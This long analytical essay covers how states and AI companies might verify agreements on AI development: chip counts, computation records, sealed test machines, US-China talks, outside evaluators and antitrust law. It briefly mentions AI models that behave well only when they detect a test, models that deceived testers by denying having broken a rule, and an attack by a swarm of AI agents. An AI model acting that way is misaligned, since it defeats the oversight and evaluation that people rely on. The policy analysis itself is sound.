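In the model, two states can always reach an agreement if inspections leak nothing useful, however quickly a cheat could arm. With perfect monitoring, the monitoring state would learn of any cheating at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement, so it loses nothing by trying one. This matters for AI because people often assume that such a fast-moving technology can't be controlled. The result holds only if some level of access would reveal every violation, though. Inspectors can find a missile factory, but they might miss a better way of training a model, which may exist only as a few pages of code.

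### Iraq's palaces and a Soviet missile factory

After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended these programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that it did so because Saddam Hussein feared being overthrown. The United States was helping his opponents, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to search his palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected him.

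Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime, which is good evidence that they saw the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman say the war would not have happened without this trade-off, but that is hard to establish because American leaders also had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

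The United States and the Soviet Union worked around this problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The missiles were on mobile launchers and could evade satellites by moving at night, so the treaty needed inspections. In the first round of talks, the Americans proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods.

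In the second round, the Americans asked for access to only one missile factory. They designed a sensor for its exit that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Both governments knew the Soviets could still hide some violations, but thought the remaining chance of detection was high enough.

This is a useful precedent for AI, but it doesn't show that clever equipment was enough by itself. The Soviet leadership had also concluded that its military was resisting inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence, and relations were improving, so the same sensor might have failed a few years earlier.

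### What would have to be checked?

Rival states could agree to limit the size of the models they train, to test models before releasing them, or to keep AI out of certain military decisions, and each agreement would require different evidence of compliance.

Between the world wars, the great powers were able to limit battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it. They failed to limit air forces, partly because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. A large data centre is also easy to detect, since satellites can see the buildings and it needs an enormous amount of electricity. But the work inside is more like aircraft production, because the same chips can run a hospital's software one day and train a system for finding military targets the next.

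Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how the overlap between a technology's civilian and military uses affects arms control. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors must look more closely to detect a violation. Close inspection exposes more secrets if the technology is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI seems to have both problems.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) surveys ways to detect unauthorised AI development. Some need no cooperation, such as satellite images and customs records, while others require special features in chips or access to buildings. The survey leaves open how to detect the unauthorised use of a finished system, which may be harder because running a model can take far fewer chips than training it.

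The table summarises four main proposals.

| Method | What it could prove | What it could leak | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much computing power a state has declared | Total capacity and the location of military computers | Sales and export records do, but not a shared register |
| Data-centre inspections | Which machines are at a site | Layout, security arrangements and other work at the site | The method is familiar, but rivals have no agreement to use it for AI |
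| Records of computation | That chips did the work their owner declared | Code, data and the model, unless a sealed machine does the checking | As research and partial prototypes |
| Tests that hide the model | That a particular model got a particular result | The result and possibly the test | Some components do, but not a system that rival states both trust |

### Counting chips and visiting data centres

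Counting chips is useful because the number of chips a state has limits what it can build in a given time. Suppose each chip performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second and a training run uses 40% of that capacity. In 90 days, 100,000 chips would complete about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. A state that had hidden 5,000 chips would need 1,800 days, or almost five years, to do the same with them. But if better methods cut the computation needed by two-thirds, the secret project would take 600 days. A limit based on chip counts therefore becomes weaker as methods improve, unless the states keep lowering it.

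A register would also be only as reliable as the records behind it. Smugglers already get restricted chips past export controls, and a state might refuse to say how many chips its armed forces own.

Inspectors could visit declared sites, check serial numbers and compare the number of machines with the electricity supply. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many of the ideal technical solutions for verification are not yet feasible. They think greater access, including physical inspections, can often make up for this, so they remain hopeful that sufficiently motivated governments could verify ambitious agreements.

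However, a state with secrets will resist giving inspectors greater access. Coe and Vaynman would expect inspections to be easier at civilian sites that contain few other secrets, and private companies own most of the large American data centres. But these data centres also hold the companies' most valuable models, which a visitor might try to steal. Machines next to those being inspected may also be running confidential work for a customer, possibly an intelligence agency.

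### Checking the computation

An inspector who counts chips still doesn't know what they are doing. A developer could keep records that let the inspector check, without handing over the whole training run:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and gives the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy.
2. After the run, the inspector picks some of the intervals between copies at random.
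3. For each one, the developer supplies the earlier copy, the code and the data to a computer that both sides trust, which repeats the calculation.
4. If the result matches the fingerprint of the next copy, the developer did what it declared in that interval.

If the developer cheated in a share f of the intervals, an inspector who checks n intervals at random has about a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of finding at least one false record. With 50 checks, that chance is 92% if the developer cheated in 5% of the intervals, but only 39% if it cheated in 1%. The inspector would need about 300 checks to have a 95% chance of catching cheating in 1% of the intervals.

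Chips do not always give exactly the same answer when they repeat a large calculation, so an honest developer's record can fail to match. The method also checks only the work that the developer declared. Sensors that measure power use, or devices that monitor traffic between chips, might reveal undeclared work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, covers all these techniques and proposes six layers of verification. Some are built into the chips, some use separate equipment and some rely on people, including whistleblowers. Combining them makes sense because a state that had learned to fool a sensor would still have to keep its engineers quiet. A whistleblower can also report a data centre that never appeared in any record, though nobody can control what else that person reveals.

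With separate equipment, states also don't have to trust the chipmaker. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the American company Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that the chips contained backdoors. China would probably be just as suspicious of an American chip that reported on its own activity.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology, although verifying some of them would require equipment that might take a few years to develop and install. Such forecasts are hard to assess until a hostile intelligence service has tried to defeat the equipment.

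### Confirming a claim without showing the model

Suppose a government claims that its newest model cannot help someone make a biological weapon. Its rival wants proof, but the government won't hand over the model. The two could together build a sealed computer, put the model and an agreed test inside, and have it output only "pass" or "fail". This would let the rival check the claim without seeing the model, roughly as the sensor at the Soviet factory let inspectors check missiles.

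Another solution, from cryptography, is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Researchers have produced such proofs for fairly small language models, but generating one takes far more computation than running the model. The sealed computer therefore seems more practical for the largest models in the near future.

A sealed computer would act as a neutral inspector. Coe and Vaynman think such an inspector could in principle avoid the trade-off between transparency and security, but only if both sides believe that it is impartial and that the other side hasn't penetrated it. The engineers who build the computer have political loyalties, so each side would need to examine every component.

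Even a perfect machine would prove only that one model passed one test. The government could use a different model afterwards, so inspectors would also need to check that the tested model's fingerprint matches that of the system in use. A model that detects the test could behave well only while inside the machine. The result itself can also be sensitive. If a model fails a test because it is too skilled at cyberattacks, a rival may learn that the government has a powerful weapon.

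"Pacing the Frontier," the computer scientists' open letter of July 2026, asked the American government to support work on such tools. The request is sensible even if no agreement is close, because engineers may need years to build equipment that a rival would trust, and leaders can change their minds within weeks. Developing the tools doesn't commit anyone to slowing down, which may have made the letter easier to sign.

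### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other, and neither requires inspections. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Boston 25 News' *Bessent* (2026) quotes him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

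Later that week, President Trump and President Xi agreed in Washington to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. China's foreign ministry confirmed both, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and said the next round of talks would take place in November. ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reports that Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, said it isn't clear whom to call because most governments have no AI department.

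On 10 November, Bessent described the dialogue in more detail. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He didn't claim that they had exchanged anything yet. If they do share these practices, each could learn how the other tests its models, but not whether it ran the tests or what it found.

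A week later, official statements still did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese state news agency gave a vaguer account, in which Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent's version would go considerably further than Xi and President Biden did in 2024, when they agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

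Human involvement in military decisions would also be extremely hard to verify. A person who approves a computer's recommendation within two seconds is involved in the decision, but that wouldn't reassure a rival much. To find out how carefully people review recommendations, inspectors would have to see inside the other side's military command system, where the security risk is about as high as it can be.

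On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, a notable change for a president who had opposed regulation as a gift to China. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details about what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also describes the disputes over chips and export controls as unresolved. These controls don't rule out cooperation on accidents, but they make chip counts more sensitive,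 because a state trying to get round them won't want to tell its rival how many chips it has.

Domestic politics may also affect what the two leaders can deliver. One analyst told CNA that Trump had less room to keep his promises after the Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. But uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can also make an arms control agreement between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's 2026 summary of Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement*.

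### The Paris call

On 9 November, French President Macron brought together about 50 participants to discuss AI safety. The resulting "Paris call for AI safety and security" has more detailed commitments than anything the United States and China have announced. The leaders of France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

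BetaKit reports that the American and Chinese governments did not sign the declaration, and neither did Google or Meta. Bessent attended, as did leaders from Britain and Japan, but none of the three countries was among the first signatories. Others can still sign.

According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, especially for risks from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. They also agreed to strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents. Governments plan to give whistleblowers secure channels, and developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models.

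The exception for sensitive results is reasonable, since nobody should publish instructions for an attack. But the results that would matter most to a worried rival are likely to be sensitive, and the signatories would presumably decide for themselves which to withhold. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French presidency's statement gave no timetable and no penalties for breaking the promises. The Paris call could still produce common test formats and definitions of an incident, which the United States and China could adopt later without signing anything.

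### A shared assessment of the danger

States can also compare their views of AI's risks without revealing secrets. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews published evidence on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work. More than 100 experts contributed to it. It doesn't recommend particular policies, which probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it.

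A shared assessment of the danger could be important because rivals who disagree about it may fail to agree on a limit even with perfect inspection. The International AI Safety Report summarizes public evidence, so it can include little about secret military systems or unreleased models. Even so, the two leading AI powers didn't both formally support the 2026 edition. *Time* reported that China backed it, but the United States, which had backed the previous edition, declined.

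### Lessons from the Cold War

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that rivals take to prevent misunderstandings, such as setting up hotlines and giving advance notice of military exercises. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, which went into service at the end of August. Operators at each end sent regular test messages. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the leaders used it to explain what their navies were doing in the Mediterranean.

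A working channel needs people on duty at both ends with the authority to wake their leaders, agreement on what counts as an incident, and regular tests. By those standards, the AI channel was still only an announcement in mid-November 2026. Even with a working channel, one side may not answer. The American and Chinese defence ministries already had a telephone link in February 2023, but China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

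A channel for warnings can help even if the two sides distrust each other. Suppose an AI system from one country disrupts a power grid in another, and the second country's government thinks there is a 30% chance that this was an attack rather than an accident. Suppose also that 60% of governments that had an accident would send a warning within an hour, but only 5% of attackers would, because a warning helps the victim defend itself. If a warning arrives in that hour, the estimated chance of an attack falls to 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.42), or about 3%. If no warning arrives, it rises to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.28), or about 50%.

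Once two countries have a channel for warning each other about accidents, a government that fails to send a warning looks guilty, even if its officials were merely slow or hadn't yet noticed the accident. A badly staffed channel could therefore be worse than none, since silence wouldn't look suspicious without one. The countries have good reason to test the channel often and agree in advance how soon a warning should arrive.

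Agreeing to a communication channel reveals little about whether a state will restrain its AI development, since a state that intended to race would also want to avoid an accidental war. Frequent meetings also reveal little, unless officials learn something that a racing state would have hidden.

Some later Cold War measures did provide that sort of information. In the Helsinki agreement of 1975, European states, the United States and Canada promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. In Stockholm in 1986, they agreed to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops, and to accept a few inspections a year that they had no right to refuse. A government secretly preparing an invasion would have found those inspections much harder to accept than a telephone line. It took 23 years to get from the hotline to compulsory inspections, and AI developers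 could build many generations of systems in that time.

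## What do rival AI companies share, and what holds them back?

AI companies can share information with each other without negotiating a treaty. The largest American developers publish reports on the dangers of their models and exchange some warnings in private, and two of them have tested each other's products. In autumn 2026 they also made a series of new promises. They have put some into practice, but others exist only on paper or in newspaper reports, so the table shows the position in early December 2026.

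| Arrangement | Who learns something | What they learn | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety reports | Everyone | Whatever the company chooses to describe | In operation |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Flaws, threats and worrying capabilities | In operation since 2025, with few public details |
| OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models | Both companies, then the public | How released models behave | Done in 2025; reported talks on a binding agreement |
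| Evaluators working inside a company | The evaluators, then the public | Internal data and practice, with deletions | In operation at Anthropic; promised by OpenAI |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not yet clear | Common standards for tests and incident reports | Planned |
| White House accord | Mainly each company's board | Whether safety controls work | Signed; first deadline 31 December 2026 |

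### Public reports

A developer usually publishes a "system card" or "model card" with each major model, describing the tests it ran, the dangerous abilities it found and the safeguards it added. These reports are public, so rivals can read them. Their main weakness is that the company chooses what goes in them. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive acknowledging that, although its reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

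Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and occasionally Google have often contained embarrassing or very alarming material. But he doubts that a law requiring such reports could stop a determined company from gaming them.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, measures how much companies disclose. It has 100 yes-or-no questions about how a company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. A company gets one point for each item it has made public. The average score was 37 in October 2023. It rose to 58 in May 2024, when companies could send the researchers information they hadn't published before, and fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 in that edition, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored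 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release.

Changes to the index explain part of the fall in the average score. The third edition had new questions and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Adding three companies that score 15 each to ten that average 58 would lower the average to 48. But some of the decline seems real, because Meta's score roughly halved, and the company had published a long technical paper on its Llama 3 models but none on Llama 4.

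A higher score doesn't necessarily help rivals cooperate. The index gives credit for disclosing details of data and computing power that a competitor could use, and a company could earn many of the points without much safety testing. The companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one.

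### Private warnings

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to steal or misuse a model, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a legal study of cooperation between AI companies, Felstead (2025) notes that very little about how the agreement works is public. Outsiders can't tell how many warnings the members have sent, or whether any member has withheld information the others needed.

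A jailbreak is probably the easiest thing to share through such an agreement. The same trick often works on several companies' models, the recipient can act on the warning at once, and the sender reveals almost nothing about how its own model works. A worrying capability is harder to share, because warning rivals about it also shows them how far the company has got. The Forum's reach is also limited, since neither xAI nor any Chinese developer belonged to it in late 2025.

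### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results that August. Each gave the other access through its API, the connection that lets outside software use a model, with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that o3, which reasons at length before answering, behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help a simulated user with plainly harmful requests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found them easier to jailbreak than its own reasoning models. The Claude models also refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, whereas OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Mint reports that Anthropic's models were more likely to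 deceive testers by denying having broken a rule.

These results can help companies find blind spots, since a company that has trained a model to pass its own tests may learn more from a test it has never seen. They can't show which company's models are safer overall, because each company used tests it had developed for its own models and knew less about how to run the other's models.

Felstead points out that the companies tested only models that were already public. A rival worried about a race wants to know what a developer has not yet released and whether it delays a launch when a test goes badly, but tests of public models don't show either.

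Commercial disputes can also interfere with cooperation. In August 2025 *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff had broken the terms of service, which forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing, but the testing then depended on Anthropic's goodwill.

A contract could keep such tests going even if the companies fall out again. Mint, citing a report in The Information, writes that the two companies have been negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models through API access. Neither would keep data from the tests. That condition matters because a company can use a rival's answers to train its own model. The talks are a step towards making the 2025 experiment routine, but the reported terms would again leave out unreleased models.

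### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that called for slower development, proposed letting outsiders see unreleased work. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was speeding up AI research, and an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents in July had shown the danger. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
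2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Using evaluators is the first step because they could check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

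Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given access to six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six have company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk staff have. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic designs its models.

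METR doesn't need permission to publish. Anthropic can make it delete information in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified. This right is useful because readers who can't see the deleted text can still learn whether an independent party objected.

METR is the only evaluator with access like an employee's. Evaluators in the middle of Anthropic's three tiers see less, but can publish without the company's approval. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

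Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is somewhat flattering, because a bank can't send its examiners away and they work for an authority that can punish it. Anthropic invited METR, and could presumably end the arrangement if it was willing to accept the bad publicity.

METR published a report on the pace of Anthropic's work on 5 November, based on a separate review that began earlier in the year. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. METR's researchers had seen test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company had deleted a lot and that this made METR's work harder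 to check. He said that explaining the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show others how to go faster.

This limit on disclosure seems sensible, because rivals learn how fast Anthropic is moving, which helps them judge whether it is holding back, but they don't learn how to copy it. They still have to trust METR's judgement. An evaluator can make honest restraint easier to believe, but it can't make a company hold back. The report can't have reassured rivals much, since it showed that Anthropic had doubled its own speed while calling for a slowdown. Most of the year it covered, though, came before that call.

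Mowshowitz thinks the promise of employee-like access has not been entirely kept. He credits the companies with letting evaluators in, but says that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide, which makes full access expensive and annoying to provide. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now wants legislation to cover evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing more generally. A legal duty would address the difference from banking, because a company could no longer withdraw evaluators' access.

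### A planned standards body

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested in July 2026 that the United States should create an organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

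Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarises later reports about the plan. The three companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but nobody has said how it would enforce them. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but they went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

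Without that oversight, the comparison with FINRA is weak. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. A voluntary body of AI companies would lack this legal backing, so a member that disliked a ruling could leave and keep selling its models. The authority could still help with definitions and test formats, which companies need before they can compare results, but it would do little to restrain a company determined to race.

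### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page, voluntary document with four layers of control. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole arrangement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or set a single testing method.

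Officials met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The deadlines improve on open-ended promises, but a company could meet them all with a lenient auditor and a low minimum standard.

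The accord will probably help each company understand itself more than it helps rivals trust it. The four layers send information up to the board, and none requires an auditor to tell the public or the other signatories what it found. But the companies also agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices. These meetings could become an important channel between them, and they include Meta and xAI, which are not among the three companies planning the standards body.

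### Secrets and staff

Anthropic's deletions show that companies most want to protect how they design and train their models and how much computing power they use. A company can share a test result without these details, but the result is then much harder to prove, so the reader usually has to rely on an evaluator.

Competition for staff makes companies more protective. Felstead mentions a report that Meta lured one engineer from Apple with a package worth more than $200 million. People who change jobs take what they know with them, and California, where most leading American developers are based, generally doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. A joint safety project would introduce a company's best researchers to the people most likely to hire them away. The companies can't solve this by promising not to recruit from each other. In 2010 the Justice Department made Apple, Google and four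 other technology companies end agreements not to approach one another's employees.

Amodei sees a benefit in the same competition. When people accept jobs at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This may well be true, but he is a chief executive describing his own company's appeal. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think it makes them sound like a good fit, which could lead other employers to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. The method also works only for practices that outsiders can see and that researchers care about.

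### What competition law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output as illegal, however good the reasons for them. For most other agreements, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm, an approach called the rule of reason.

Felstead expects most exchanges of safety information to survive a legal challenge. Two companies can probably test each other's models, tell each other about accidents or develop a common measure of model robustness. The risk comes from commercial information shared alongside the safety information. If the companies also learned each other's release dates or planned prices, they could compete less fiercely without agreeing to. Access to an unreleased model might be enough to reveal when a product is coming, which makes it harder for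 companies to test each other's models before release.

A joint delay is legally riskier because the companies would be agreeing to supply less. Felstead analyses a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under this scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and on similar models, and other developers hear of the failure and stop too. They all resume once they meet certain safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on what makes them stop.

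| Why the developers stop | Legal risk in Felstead's analysis |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| They have signed a contract with each other | Considerable, because it looks like an agreement to limit output |
| Each has promised the same outside auditor to stop when told | Uncertain |
| The law requires it | None |

Felstead thinks companies in the third case could argue for the rule of reason if the auditor was independent and its tests left no room for discretion. Courts have applied that rule where rivals must cooperate for a product to exist, as sports teams do when they agree on the rules of a game. The comparison seems strained, because an AI company can sell a chatbot without its competitors' help.

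OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it could face the same difficulty. OpenAI is free to stop competing whenever it likes, but assisting the rival would presumably need the rival's consent, and a court might then see the arrangement as an agreement to reduce output.

Felstead's proposals would remove some of this uncertainty:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts already apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research. The act excludes restrictions on output, and Felstead would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.
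- Congress could exempt exchanges of information about the risks of frontier models, as a 2015 law does for cybersecurity threats.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and say which safety work is safe from prosecution.
- Companies could describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask how it would respond, a procedure known as a business review.

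Guidance would be quicker than legislation but less secure, because private companies and individuals could still sue and a new administration could withdraw it. An American exemption also wouldn't protect a company from European competition law.

Some of these ideas have advanced since then. The two agencies have asked for comments on new guidelines, and the CEI, a free-market advocacy group, responded by asking for clear protection for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. As described, the exemption does not cover an agreement to slow down. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that the proposal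 had become part of the annual defence bill, but that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI legislation before the end of the year.

### Do the companies need a waiver?

Amodei wrote in September that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said days later that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He pointed out that airlines have long helped each other with safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that several antitrust experts agreed with him, citing an official statement that companies may share information about cybersecurity.

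Lehane and Amodei disagree less than it appears. Lehane was talking about discussions of safety, and Felstead's analysis suggests he is right that most of those are already lawful. Amodei also wants companies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, which carries a real legal danger. Companies that start by exchanging accident reports would be unwise to move on to discussing launch dates on the assumption that the same rules apply.

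Amodei's request met a hostile reception in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". In his view, the regulation would keep new competitors out and the exemption would let the existing ones cooperate. He was speaking personally and didn't name Anthropic. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to permit a coordinated slowdown, much broader than the narrow waiver Amodei described.

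Ferguson and Amodei also view the pace of AI model releases differently. Amodei thinks the pace is the danger. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August Ferguson cited almost weekly releases of new models as evidence of healthy competition.

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but objects to a few large companies writing them under an antitrust waiver. Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with these companies and would have to follow their rules, but his objection may still be valid.

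Whether smaller companies would suffer depends on what the large ones agreed to do. If the large companies only slowed down, smaller ones could catch up more easily. Customers would be more likely to lose out, because they would wait longer for better products and might pay more for existing ones. Expensive common standards are more likely to shut out competitors. If required audits cost $30 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that takes in $30 billion, but 20% at one that takes in $150 million. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by exempting smaller companies, as California did when it limited the heaviest duties in its 2025 AI safety law to developers with revenue above $500 million. A private standards body could do the same, and could address part of Gomez's complaint by giving smaller developers and independent experts a vote.

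Antitrust specialists mostly take a position between Amodei's and Lehane's. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the specialists consulted opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. The Chamber is a business lobby, quotes its experts anonymously and doesn't say how many replied, so this is only a rough guide to opinion. One expert warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that limit competition. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept danger to the public as an excuse for suppressing competition.

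That precedent is a serious obstacle for companies that want to defend a joint slowdown by arguing that racing is dangerous, because the engineers lost with a similar argument. The companies' legal position would be much stronger if a law required them to slow down. But Trump has called the warnings about AI a hoax and strongly opposes guardrails on its development, so Washington is unlikely to pass such a law soon.

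## Does admitting accidents build trust or punish the honest?

Competition law probably lets AI companies tell each other about accidents, but they have other reasons to keep quiet. When a company admits that its AI broke into someone else's computers, every other developer can look for the same weakness, while the company that admitted it faces lawsuits, lost customers and questions from politicians.

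### Why a company might not look

Suppose reporting an accident costs a company 10 units in legal fees and lost business, while hiding it costs 40 if outsiders find out. If the chance of discovery is q, hiding the accident costs 40q on average, so the company comes out ahead by reporting only if q is above 1/4. This calculation leaves out what other developers could learn from the report, even if that is worth far more than 10 to them.

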